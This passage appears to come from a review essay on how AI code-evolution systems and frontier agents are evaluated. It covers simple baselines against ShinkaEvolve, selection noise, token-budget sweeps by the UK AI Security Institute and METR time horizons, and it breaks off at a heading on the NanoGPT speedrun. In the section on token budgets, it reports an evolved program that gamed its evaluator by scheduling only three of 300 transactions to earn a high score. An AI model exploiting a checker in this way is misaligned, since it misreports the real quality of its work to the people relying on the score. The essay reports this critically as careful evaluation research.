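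### Two simple baselines

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested whether the added complexity of code evolution is justified. Their simplest baseline, independent sampling, sends the same prompt many times and keeps the best program.

Sequential conditioned sampling (SCS) starts with a batch of independently generated programs. For each later batch, it adds a few programs from the previous batch, along with their scores, to each prompt. It picks these at random from all the programs that ran without errors, so a program's score doesn't affect its chance of being picked. On the mathematical problems, each batch had 20 programs, each prompt included three earlier programs, and the process restarted after ten batches.

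Gideoni and colleagues compared the baselines with purpose-built systems under four kinds of budget. The last two columns give the number of problems on which each baseline matched or beat the purpose-built system.

| Task | Budget per problem | Purpose-built system | Independent sampling | SCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine mathematical problems | $20 of model calls | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
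| Scaffolds for AIME questions | about 50 evaluated scaffolds | ShinkaEvolve, ADAS | level with ShinkaEvolve | not run |
| Ten MLE-bench competitions | 24 hours | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Ten ALE-Bench LITE problems | 50 programs | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Careless use probably did not hold ShinkaEvolve back. Risi works at Sakana AI, Gideoni did part of the work as an intern there, and Lange helped with the ShinkaEvolve runs. The team also adjusted ShinkaEvolve's settings for the mathematical problems because the defaults were not competitive.

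### Mathematical problems at $20 each

The nine problems came from the AlphaEvolve paper, and all methods used Google's Gemini 2.5 models. For $20, ShinkaEvolve could generate 500 to 800 programs. It took about ten hours per problem, while the baselines took one to three hours because they can run many programs in parallel.

"At least as well" includes ties, and all three methods reached the same value on two of the nine problems. On the other seven, SCS beat ShinkaEvolve four times and lost three times, while independent sampling beat it twice and lost five times. Both records are close to what coin flips would produce. If each of the seven results were a fair coin flip, a given method would lose five or more 23% of the time. The results are good evidence that ShinkaEvolve has no large advantage at this budget, but weak evidence that SCS is better.

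They are weaker still because Gideoni and colleagues had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary methods 40 times on each of five tasks. On Cloudcast, a task about planning cheap data transfers between cloud servers, EvoX had the worst expected score with one run but the best when the user keeps the best of 40. The method that ranks first in single runs can therefore differ from the one that ranks first when restarts are allowed.

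*ExpEvolve* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) later repeated part of the comparison with three runs per method. It gave each method 200 programs on 11 mathematical tasks, using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. SCS had a higher average score than ShinkaEvolve on all 11 tasks when it generated ten batches of 20 programs, and on nine when it generated 20 batches of ten. This supports the finding of Gideoni and colleagues with a different model, although a limit of 200 programs gives ShinkaEvolve little opportunity to benefit from its archive.

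AlphaEvolve is harder to compare because its budget is unknown and probably much higher, so Gideoni and colleagues leave it out of their rankings. SCS matched or beat its published results on four of the nine problems. But on the kissing number problem in 11 dimensions, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593, against 438 for both baselines and 402 for ShinkaEvolve. A larger budget, better instructions and the search method could each explain the gap. Outsiders may now be able to measure these effects, since AlphaEvolve became generally available on Google Cloud in July 2026, according to an update to the announcement by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025).

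The $20 spent on each problem was also small by current standards, at less than 1% of what the median OpenAI researcher used in a day in October 2026. Gideoni and colleagues reply that it exceeds the roughly $12 cost of ShinkaEvolve's original circle packing run, and that other researchers found a simple pipeline competitive in formal proof search at hundreds of dollars per experiment.

### Hints and problem formulations

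A comparison at equal budgets can still be unfair if one system receives more help. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing gives the best known total, suggests placing circles at the corners and edges, and recommends particular optimization routines. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve three times with this prompt and three times with a prompt that only described the task. ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with the hints and in one of the three without them.

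Six runs are weak evidence that the hints helped. If the hints had no effect and four of the six runs were going to succeed anyway, all three hinted runs would be among the successes one time in five. But the hints clearly could save a search much of its work, which would make a system tested with them seem to need fewer programs than a competitor tested without them. Every method therefore received the plain prompt in the main comparison.

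Hints written for one system may also fail to help another. With ShinkaEvolve's prompt, the best total fell from 2.632 to 2.626 for independent sampling and from 2.6359 to 2.621 for SCS. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that the prompt was written to prevent mistakes that ShinkaEvolve tends to make. In an earlier test, however, independent sampling matched ShinkaEvolve's best result within 1,000 samples when it was given a function that computes the largest possible radii.

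Changing the problem's formulation had a larger effect than changing the search method. In one of the nine problems, the uncertainty inequality, the goal is to find a function that makes a certain constant as small as possible. The usual formulation builds the function from a few standard polynomials and searches over their coefficients. Before AlphaEvolve the best value was 0.3523, and AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines all lowered it to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed more polynomials and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached 0.3482, about twenty times the improvement achieved with the old formulation.

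They conclude that the formulation sets a limit that simple and complex searches reach about equally well. This fits the results on the uncertainty inequality, but it can't be the whole explanation on the kissing number problem, where all three methods stopped far below a value already known to be possible. A better search or a better model may still help there. In the ExpEvolve study, SCS with the newer DeepSeek model reached 582 spheres in all three runs with ten batches of 20 programs, but averaged 413 with 20 batches of ten.

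A $20 budget leaves out the work people do to formulate the problem. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reports that most of the mathematical experiments took hours to set up. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts working with the system, describes many months of effort to find the constraints and scoring rules that led it to valid solutions. Months of an expert's time would cost far more than the model calls in any of these comparisons.

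### Selection noise

Circle packing has an exact score, so the highest-scoring of 1,000 packings is the best of them. When scores vary between measurements of the same candidate, picking the highest score favors lucky measurements and so overstates how good that candidate is.

Its size is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose 50 candidates are equally good, and each measurement adds an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation s. Write the errors as s·z, where each z is a draw from the standard normal distribution. If Φ(z) is the probability that one draw falls below z, the probability that all 50 do is Φ(z)⁵⁰. Differentiating gives the probability density of the largest draw, 50φ(z)Φ(z)⁴⁹, where φ is the standard normal density. The average of the largest draw is therefore

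∫ z · 50 φ(z) Φ(z)⁴⁹ dz ≈ 2.25

The winner's score overstates its quality by about 2.25s, even though selecting it brought no improvement. The inflation is 1.54s with 10 candidates and 2.75s with 200. Because it grows slowly with the number of candidates but in direct proportion to s, an evaluator can reduce it more by measuring more precisely than by considering fewer candidates.

Real candidates differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. If measurement noise and true scores are both normally distributed, with standard deviations s and t, the winner of 50 appears 2.25√(s² + t²) better than the average candidate. Noise accounts for s²/(s² + t²) of that lead. When s and t are equal, half the lead disappears, on average, when the winner is measured again.

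### Scaffolds that did worse on new questions

Gideoni and colleagues observed such a loss when they compared methods for designing scaffolds, in this case programs that answer AIME questions with up to ten calls to GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model. Testing the scaffolds accounts for most of the cost. They estimate that one published run of ADAS, an earlier system for designing scaffolds, cost $300 for about 50 evaluations. They therefore limited independent sampling to 50 evaluated scaffolds, compared with about 60 for ShinkaEvolve and up to 90 for ADAS.

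The methods selected scaffolds by their accuracy on the 30 questions of AIME 2024, each asked three times. Every selected scaffold scored more than ten percentage points lower on AIME 2025. Simple majority voting, which was not selected by search, dropped by only about five points and scored higher than all of them on AIME 2025.

Selection noise can plausibly account for the difference. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing the standard deviation of an AIME score to 0.5 points would take more than 60 repetitions of each question. The standard deviation shrinks with the square root of the number of repetitions, so with three it is about 2.2 points. If 50 scaffolds were equally good, the best score among them would be expected to exceed their true score by 2.25 standard deviations, or about five points. Majority voting also lost five points, presumably because the 2025 questions are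 harder, which brings the expected drop to about ten. This estimate is rough because the scaffolds were not equally good and the noise estimate comes from majority voting over five answers.

When the team retested the chosen scaffolds with ten repetitions, accuracy also fell on the 2024 questions. Harder new questions cannot explain that drop. ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had a 0.49 probability of beating the one from independent sampling in a given test, so the apparent difference between the two methods was noise.

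### Measuring the leaders again

The simplest remedy is to retest the leading candidates and discard their first scores. Testing 50 scaffolds three times each and the top ten another ten times takes 250 passes through the questions, half the 500 needed to test all 50 ten times. If the ten leaders are equally good, the inflation falls from about five points to about two. The winner still needs a fresh test before anyone reports its score.

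Gideoni and colleagues call this an *evaluation cascade*. AlphaEvolve has a feature of the same name that runs new programs on easy tests first and drops those that do badly. This saves experiment compute, but it corrects selection noise only if the later stages also measure more precisely.

Timing measurements need similar care. In the study of least-squares algorithms, programs running in parallel slowed one another down, so the researchers measured the candidates again in a separate validation phase instead of using search scores to pick the final winner.

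Gideoni and colleagues also propose a different way to choose among the leading candidates. The *probability of dominance* is the chance that one run of a candidate scores higher than one run of each of its rivals, with ties shared. Suppose one scaffold always scores 20%, while another scores 12% nine times in ten and 100% otherwise. The second has the higher average, 20.8%, but the first scores higher 90% of the time. The better choice depends on whether the user values average accuracy or a dependable result.

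With both remedies, independent sampling found a scaffold that beat every scaffold chosen without them. But it did only about as well as majority voting over ten answers, which requires no search, so the benefit of searching was modest.

### Machine learning competitions and optimization contests

MLE-bench is a benchmark made from competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a given dataset. An agent trains models and submits predictions, and its score can be compared with the human competitors' scores and with the cut-offs for bronze, silver and gold medals. Gideoni and colleagues used ten of these competitions, with 24 hours and one graphics processor (GPU) for each.

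The baselines were also compared with AIDE, a code evolution system built for Kaggle competitions. SCS did better than AIDE in six competitions, and SCS and AIDE each earned at least a bronze medal in five. Some score differences were tiny, such as 0.9623 against 0.9620 in one competition. Independent sampling did better than AIDE in only two competitions.

On these tasks, programs written in a single attempt almost never ran, so even the two simple baselines needed an added step that used error messages to repair the code until it worked. Feedback from earlier attempts clearly matters here, but a complex rule for choosing which attempts to build on may not.

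ALE-Bench LITE consists of ten optimization problems from programming contests, and every method generated 50 programs for each. Both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the ten problems. Gideoni and colleagues suggest that small edits are an inefficient use of so few programs, or that working strictly in sequence can commit ShinkaEvolve to a poor approach early. Lange and colleagues had similarly found in their own test of the system that its solutions often stayed close to the initial program.

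### Programs, tokens or dollars

Evolutionary methods use more tokens per program than independent sampling because their prompts contain earlier programs. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, measured the difference in 600 runs of three evolutionary methods on five tasks. With OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, evolution used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens for each new program, while independent sampling used between 4,000 and 6,000. Studies that compared equal numbers of programs therefore gave evolution about six times the token budget.

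Correcting for the sixfold gap reduced evolution's average advantage only from 9% to 7%, because independent sampling had almost stopped improving and gained little from the extra attempts. On 12 of the 15 combinations of task and method, evolution was ahead by 5% or less, or slightly behind. The other three all came from one geometry problem, Heilbronn triangles, where evolution led by 23% to 28%. Independent sampling had also come last on a version of this problem in the $20 comparison.

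Checking the winning programs led to a much larger correction. On a task about scheduling 300 database transactions, the best evolved program had scored five times as high as independent sampling by scheduling only three of the transactions, which the evaluator accepted. Once Oved and colleagues required complete schedules, the advantage fell to 2%. No budget rule would have revealed this flaw in the evaluator, and a longer search has more chances to find such flaws.

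The small advantages may understate what code evolution can do. It was still improving when the comparison stopped, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash it led by an average of 30% on three of the tasks, even at equal token budgets. Small percentage gains can also matter in mathematics. For example, AlphaEvolve set a new circle packing record by improving on the previous one by only 0.07%.

Running candidate programs can cost more than the tokens used to generate them. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), running one candidate takes about five hours on a GPU. Suppose this costs $10, an evolutionary proposal costs 6 cents and an independent sample costs 1 cent. Each program then costs $10.06 with evolution and $10.01 with random sampling, so it is fair to compare the methods at equal numbers of programs. When running a program costs almost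 nothing, the same comparison gives evolution about six times the budget.

### Evidence for designed searches

*TurboEvolve* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case for a designed search at an equal budget. Its system asks the model for several different programs in one reply, so it sends the long prompt only once for all of them. It starts with five programs per call, then asks for more when the search stalls and fewer when it progresses steadily.

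One study compared TurboEvolve with three other evolutionary systems on five mathematical tasks and three GPU programming tasks, running each system five times per task with each of two Gemini models. The other systems could spend up to TurboEvolve's average for the task, roughly $1 to $10 per run. TurboEvolve's best score ranked first in 15 of the 16 combinations of task and model. Comparing the best of five runs favors systems whose scores vary widely, but with Gemini 2.5 Flash TurboEvolve also had the best average score on all eight tasks.

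Part of this advantage comes from TurboEvolve's lower cost per program. TurboEvolve spent $1.12 to generate 800 circle packing programs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, while OpenEvolve, the open-source system it extends, spent $22.51. At that average price, OpenEvolve could generate only about 40 programs within the matched budget. But TurboEvolve was also ahead in 13 of 16 combinations when both systems evaluated the same number of programs, so cost does not explain the whole advantage.

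Yang and colleagues tested the benefit of joint generation more directly on the uncertainty inequality. They replaced each call for several programs with separate calls for one program each, using the same prompt context. After about 800 programs, the average score was 0.331 with joint calls and 0.347 with separate calls, where lower is better. Programs in one reply may complement one another better because the model generates each with the others in its context. The test covered only one task and one model.

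These results do not contradict those of Gideoni and colleagues, because TurboEvolve's competitors did not include SCS, ShinkaEvolve or independent sampling from scratch. OpenEvolve, the competitor most similar to TurboEvolve in design, ranked below both simple baselines on average in Gideoni and colleagues' tests, although those tests used different models and a different budget. A simple sampler could also request several programs per call and save money in the same way.

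*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) compares evolutionary search with prompting alone for writing programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among users. Every method gets 64 proposals in each of ten runs. The evolutionary searches kept improving throughout, while prompting alone gained little after the first few programs. Evolution probably used more tokens, since the study matched the number of proposals, but a baseline that has stopped improving would gain little from a larger budget.

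ExpEvolve, which Chen and colleagues built on SCS, uses language models to identify ideas that separate high-scoring programs from low-scoring ones, then asks for new programs that use or avoid those ideas. At a limit of 200 programs, its average score equaled or beat that of SCS on all 11 tasks in both batch arrangements. The limit did not include the extra model calls that find and label the ideas, so the study shows that the design makes better use of each program, but not that it gets better results for the same money.

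## Sweeping the token budget in frontier model tests

Equal token budgets make a comparison fair, but they can be too small to show what any of the systems can do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, studied how much scores rise with larger budgets. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) allowed between 5 million and 100 million tokens per run, often more than ten times the usual limit, and recorded when each run succeeded. They conclude that small budgets can understate models' capabilities, and may do so by a wider margin as models improve. The gains were large on some benchmarks and almost nil on others, and much of the increase came from letting models answer repeatedly.

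### Long runs with repeated submissions

The main experiment covered six models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Each worked on five benchmarks:

- TerminalBench, computer tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands;
- SWE-Bench Pro, changes to real software projects;
- FrontierMath, advanced mathematics problems with answers that a program can check;
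- Humanity's Last Exam, expert-level questions from many academic fields;
- HealthBench, medical conversations that a language model grades against physicians' checklists.

McFadyen and colleagues added earlier AISI results from two cybersecurity benchmarks, one a set of 71 short tasks and the other a single long exercise. These results brought the number of models to 12.

Every model in the main experiment used the same simple scaffold. When a conversation exceeded 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the older part with a summary so that the run could continue beyond its context window. A model could submit up to 999 answers per run. After each one, the scaffold prompted it to refine the answer or try a substantially different approach. A separate language model ended the run if three or more submissions in a row meant the same thing.

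Each model ran ten times on each task. In five runs, the scaffold only confirmed that it had saved each submitted answer. In the other five, it gave oracle feedback, indicating whether each answer was correct, and the run stopped at the first correct answer. All the cybersecurity runs had oracle feedback.

Every round counts the whole conversation against the budget again, so the budgets are less extravagant than they sound. An agent whose conversation stays near 130,000 tokens uses 10 million in about 77 rounds, and most of those tokens are cheap cached input.

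### How the runs become a curve

For run i, let sᵢ be the credit it finally earns. On most of the benchmarks this is 1 if any submission was correct and 0 otherwise. On HealthBench it is the highest score that any submission received. Let κᵢ be the number of tokens the run had used when it first earned that credit. The score of the run at budget t is then

Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

and the curve is the average of Sᵢ(t) over all runs. If one run succeeds after 400,000 tokens, another after 6 million and a third never, the curve rises to one third at 400,000 and to two thirds at 6 million.

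A curve built this way can't fall, because a model that gives the right answer and later changes it keeps the credit. The points at low budgets also come from runs with a high limit. If agents with a lower limit would have planned differently, as METR warns, the curve may exaggerate the benefit of a larger budget.

### Where larger budgets helped

McFadyen and colleagues compared the score at their own token limit with the score at the limit other evaluators typically use. Some of those evaluators cap rounds or hours instead of tokens, so the team estimated the equivalent in tokens. Where typical budgets span a range, the gain is the increase over the score at the top of that range. The last column shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget, which makes the rows easier to compare.

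| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget | AISI limit | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1M | 10M | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64K | 5M | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 0.9M–7.3M | 10M | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 0.5M–16M | 30M | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16K | 10M | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench looks saturated in the fifth column and steep in the sixth. Its budget rose by only 37%, from a starting point equivalent to a 3.3-hour time limit. The longest tasks have that limit, while the median task allows 15 minutes. The starting point matters just as much in AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary for a wider audience, which reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks between 1 million and 10 million tokens. Stopping at 16 million tokens on SWE-Bench Pro lowers scores very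 little, but stopping at 1 million may lower them considerably.

The FrontierMath result is based on very little data. Each model was run 120 times on a set of twelve problems, so a gain of 11.7 points is 14 more successful runs, equivalent to between one and two problems. The gain also varied widely across models, with a reported spread of 11 points. The twelve problems are public, so newer models may have been trained on some of them.

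On Humanity's Last Exam, models had no tools and could use at most 16,000 reasoning tokens per call, so a larger budget could do little except allow more answers. Like the gains on HumanEval, the gain there came mostly from retrying rather than from thinking longer before answering.

A flat curve is also ambiguous, because runs can end before they reach the token limit. Without feedback, every run on HealthBench and 92% of runs on SWE-Bench Pro ended because the model kept repeating an answer. McFadyen and colleagues therefore treat weak gains as a property of their scaffold, not as proof that extra compute is useless on these tasks. A scaffold that searched more widely might make better use of the same limit.

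At the other extreme, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench when they reached the token limit, as were all ten models tested on the short cybersecurity tasks. This criterion was lenient: a gain of 0.3 points over the last doubling of the budget was enough to count as improving. Even so, the final scores on these benchmarks are only a lower bound on what the models could reach with more tokens.

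### What improved between model generations

McFadyen and colleagues separated three effects to find out why newer models scored higher. *Reach* is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs, so a single lucky success doesn't count. *Efficiency* is the number of output tokens the model needs for a solution, and *reliability* is how often it succeeds. Both are measured only on tasks within the model's reach. The table shows the difference between the oldest and newest model on a task of average difficulty, calculated from their regression estimates.

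| Benchmark | Reach | Output tokens per solution | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 points | no clear change | +61 points |
| Short cybersecurity tasks | +49 points | −75% | +22 points |
| TerminalBench | +25 points | −33% | +15 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 points | no clear change | +22 points |
| HealthBench | +10 points | −49% | no clear change |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +3.5 points | −19% | +10 points |

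McFadyen and colleagues conclude that reach and reliability mainly drive the gains. The number of benchmarks improved supports this, since reach rose on all six, reliability on five and efficiency on four. But gains in points can't be compared directly with percentage savings in tokens, and using a quarter as many tokens on the cybersecurity tasks is a substantial improvement that could matter more to a buyer than the extra reach.

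Efficiency is also hard to compare when newer models solve harder tasks, which may need more tokens. The team therefore repeated the calculation on tasks that every model could solve. The savings on cybersecurity shrank to about 60%, but those on the other three benchmarks with clear savings remained. AISI also reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

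The claim that small budgets increasingly understate progress also requires newer models to gain more from each extra token. Newer models clearly had steeper curves on the cybersecurity tasks, where the ranking of ten models by steepness almost matched their order of release. On FrontierMath and TerminalBench, the rank correlation between steepness and release order was 0.6 across six models, and a random ordering would produce a correlation at least that high 7% of the time. The remaining three benchmarks showed hardly any relationship. The claim is well supported for cybersecurity, plausible for mathematics and command-line work, and unsupported elsewhere.

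### What a user would receive

The curves count any correct submission, but a user without an answer key would have to choose one submission. The table shows how much the score rose from the first submission to the best result in the run.

| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with oracle feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 points | 25.2 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 points | 16.0 points |
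| HealthBench | 12.7 points | 15.7 points |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 points | 12.4 points |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 points | 7.5 points |

Feedback had a statistically significant effect on eventual success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. On Humanity's Last Exam, the published figures imply that about 24% of first answers were correct. If a question counts as solved when any answer to it is correct, the rate rises to 33% without feedback and 50% with it. The combined curve averages the two conditions and ends at 42%, well above the rate for first answers.

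McFadyen and colleagues tested this by scoring only the first or only the last submission in the runs without feedback. Scores fell on most benchmarks, and they fell most on HealthBench, because models reached a good answer and then made it worse. On SWE-Bench Pro, models that found a correct answer kept it, so a user who took the final version would lose nothing. A small pilot suggested that a language model could recover much of the loss on some benchmarks by choosing among the submissions. The main findings about longer and parallel runs held under all three scoring rules, so the shape of the curves is more reliable than the score levels.

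Oracle feedback is a fair test where a check exists in practice, such as running code or checking a formal proof. It is least realistic on expert questions without a mechanical check, which is where it helped most. A researcher who could tell the model that its answer to an open question was wrong would already have done most of the work. The 25-point gain still shows that models can search productively when something reliably rejects their mistakes.

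### One long run or several short ones

An evaluator can also divide a large budget among independent runs. McFadyen and colleagues used their recorded runs to calculate pass@k for a fixed total budget, comparing one run with ten runs that each get a tenth of the tokens. The last column gives the total budget at which ten short runs start to outperform one long run.

| Benchmark | One run | Ten runs | Ten runs pull ahead at |
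|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23K |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219K |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5M–10M |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9M–10M |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23M–30M |

When a question needs only an answer, every new attempt has a chance of success. A software task may need a million tokens of reading and editing before there is anything to submit, so splitting the budget between ten runs before it is large enough leaves all ten unfinished. Newer models also benefited less from splitting. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did better with one long run than with ten short ones.

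These figures assume a perfect verifier, and with only ten runs per task, pass@10 is imprecise for any single task.

The HealthBench gain needs a further correction. The grading model's scores differed from those of two stronger models with a standard deviation of 0.24, on a scale that runs mostly from 0 to 1. For this comparison, an answer passed if it scored at least 0.38. If the errors were normally distributed, an answer that deserved 0.25 would still pass 29% of the time. If they were also independent, at least one of ten such answers would pass 97% of the time. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors cancel out because they are as often too high as too low, but this is true of an average, not of the best score. Errors on the same question tended to be similar, so the inflation is smaller than in this example, though probably not zero. Humanity's Last Exam doesn't have this problem,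 as the grading model accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers.

### Human working time and tokens

A token limit affects long tasks more than short ones. AISI plotted the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve each task against the time a skilled person would take, using 211 of METR's tasks, mostly in software, and 78 of its own cybersecurity tasks. The relationship roughly follows a power law, tokens = c × hᵇ, where h is the human time and c and b are constants. A task that takes a person ten times as long needs ten times as many tokens if b = 1, and about five times as many if b = 0.7.

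AISI gives an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0 and some rough examples: thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week of work. The examples do not match the exponent in the form above, where even b = 1 would raise tokens only 60-fold between a minute and an hour, not a thousandfold. They fit better if human time is proportional to tokens to the power of 0.7, because tokens would then rise about 350-fold.

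The data probably understate how fast the token requirement grows, because if a long task needs more tokens than the limit allows, no agent solves it and it never appears on the chart. Individual tasks also deviate a lot from the trend, and AISI has tested the trend in only two fields.

Whatever the exact exponent, a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI's long cybersecurity exercise would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Around 8% of the short tasks went unsolved until the budget reached 10 million tokens. AISI notes that before November 2025, many models soon stopped improving however many tokens they had, because they lost track of their work or failed to recover from errors.

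### How a token limit affects the time horizon

This problem directly affects METR's time horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, evaluators run an agent six times on each task and fit a logistic curve to its successes. With the logarithm of human time on the horizontal axis, the chance of solving a task that takes a person h hours is

p(h) = 1 / (1 + (h/H)ᵃ)

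where a sets how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. At h = H the chance is 50%, so H is the 50% time horizon. It describes the difficulty of the tasks and not how long the agent works.

Suppose an agent with ample tokens solves 67% of four-hour tasks and 33% of sixteen-hour tasks. The curve through these two points has a = 1 and a horizon of 8 hours. If a token limit interrupts half of the sixteen-hour runs that would have succeeded and none of the four-hour runs, success on the long tasks drops to 17%, and the new curve crosses 50% at about 6 hours. The limit lowers the measured horizon by about a quarter, even though the agent's ability has not changed.

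METR sets a token limit and a time limit on every run, then checks whether the model had enough tokens. That should prevent the worst errors, but METR publishes one set of horizons per model rather than one for each budget, so outsiders can't see how much the limit affects the results.

AISI varied the token limit on its short cybersecurity tasks, measuring time horizons at an 80% success rate. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. This is close to the eightfold increase that the second reading of the power law predicts for a budget 20 times larger. The sevenfold increase AISI found should not be applied to METR's figures, which are based on different tasks, a different success rate and budgets that METR has checked.

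The token limit also changed how fast models appeared to improve. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, so the horizon doubled in a little under two thirds of the time it took at the smaller budget. AISI's earlier estimate of a 4.7-month doubling time used the smaller budget and covered a longer period.

Other errors in the time horizon are at least as large but may distort the trend less. Human times are uncertain, especially for long tasks. The suite in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) has 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, with a confidence interval from under 3 hours to over 12. METR also calculated that noise in the human times might inflate leading models' horizons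 enough to warrant reducing them by about 30%, though it could not rule out anything from 0% to 60%.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous writer, found that a systematic error in human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that affects all models alike leaves the trend intact. A token limit, by contrast, reduces the results of the strongest models most, because they could otherwise finish the long tasks.

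Equal ratios of human time don't correspond to equal steps in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced METR's straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve. On this curve, difficulty for AI hardly increased between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

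### Tasks that more tokens may not solve

By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe its November update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title also says that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in *MIT Technology Review*.

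Progress continued on tasks with automatic checks, but models did worse when the work required judgment. In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In another, they graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. The method is harder to apply to such tasks because someone has to score each result by hand, and a long task may have no reliable human time to compare with. METR had pointed out in January that its tasks are self-contained, whereas most months-long human projects involve working with others.

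A larger budget may do little for such work. AISI found the strongest gains where agents could check their results and recover from mistakes, and suspects that gains are weaker where feedback is missing, late or noisy. An agent that can't tell a useful evaluation from a useless one can produce many evaluations without getting closer to the goal. But nobody has published a budget sweep on METR's judgment tasks, so more tokens might still eliminate some of the failures.

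### Publishing curves, and who needs which part

McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to report scores over a range of budgets, compare models over the same range, and state the rules on submissions and feedback. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, has also called for published curves in place of single scores. Published scores often lack the information a reader needs to place them on such a curve. Of the 61 sources that the AISI team surveyed for its benchmarks, including model announcements, papers and leaderboards, 69% gave no token limit, 93% gave no cost limit, and almost half did not say how many submissions a model could make.

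A full curve is expensive to measure, and not everyone needs all of it. A safety evaluator wants to know whether a model can do something dangerous for an attacker with money and patience, so the high end of the budget range matters most. The lenient scoring is often appropriate there, because an attacker who can see whether an attempt worked needs only one success. The low end also matters because it shows what people with few resources could do. A price cut like the one for GPT-5.6 Luna brings results from the high end within reach of people with less money.

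A buyer needs to know how the success rate changes with the token budget near the point where an additional solution costs what it is worth, and the test should give the model only the feedback it will have in use. On FrontierMath, increasing the limit by 9 million tokens per run raised the success rate by 11.7 percentage points, so each additional solution took at most 77 million tokens. That is about $60 at the average price per token of the 100-round run in the first section. The same calculation for the last 14 million tokens of the limit on SWE-Bench Pro gives up to 5 billion tokens, or $4,000, per additional solution. Most runs stopped long before the limit, so the true costs are lower, perhaps much lower, but a professional software team would still have little reason to pay for those last 14 million tokens.

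## Agents and humans optimizing NanoGPT for the same money

Whether to spend another dollar on an agent also depends on what else that dollar could buy. In research, the obvious alternative is a person's time, so METR has compared agents with people on the same problems.

RE-Bench, METR's 2024 benchmark of machine learning research tasks, was an early comparison of agents and human experts. The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, an interview with METR's Neev Parikh, describes tasks ranging from speeding up GPU kernels (small programs that run on a graphics processor) to fine-tuning language models. Agents did better than the experts at low budgets and worse at high ones, because the experts gained more from extra time.

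Where two such curves cross depends on which costs are counted and how the agent uses a long budget. RE-Bench's spending curves left out experiment compute. The agent can make one long run, or make many short ones and keep the best, which turns its result into a score@k. METR regards that choice as part of the agent's setup. Agents may find good solutions to textbook problems without being able to improve code that experts have optimized for years. METR's next comparison, in July 2026, therefore used a problem with a long public history of human work.

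### The NanoGPT speedrun

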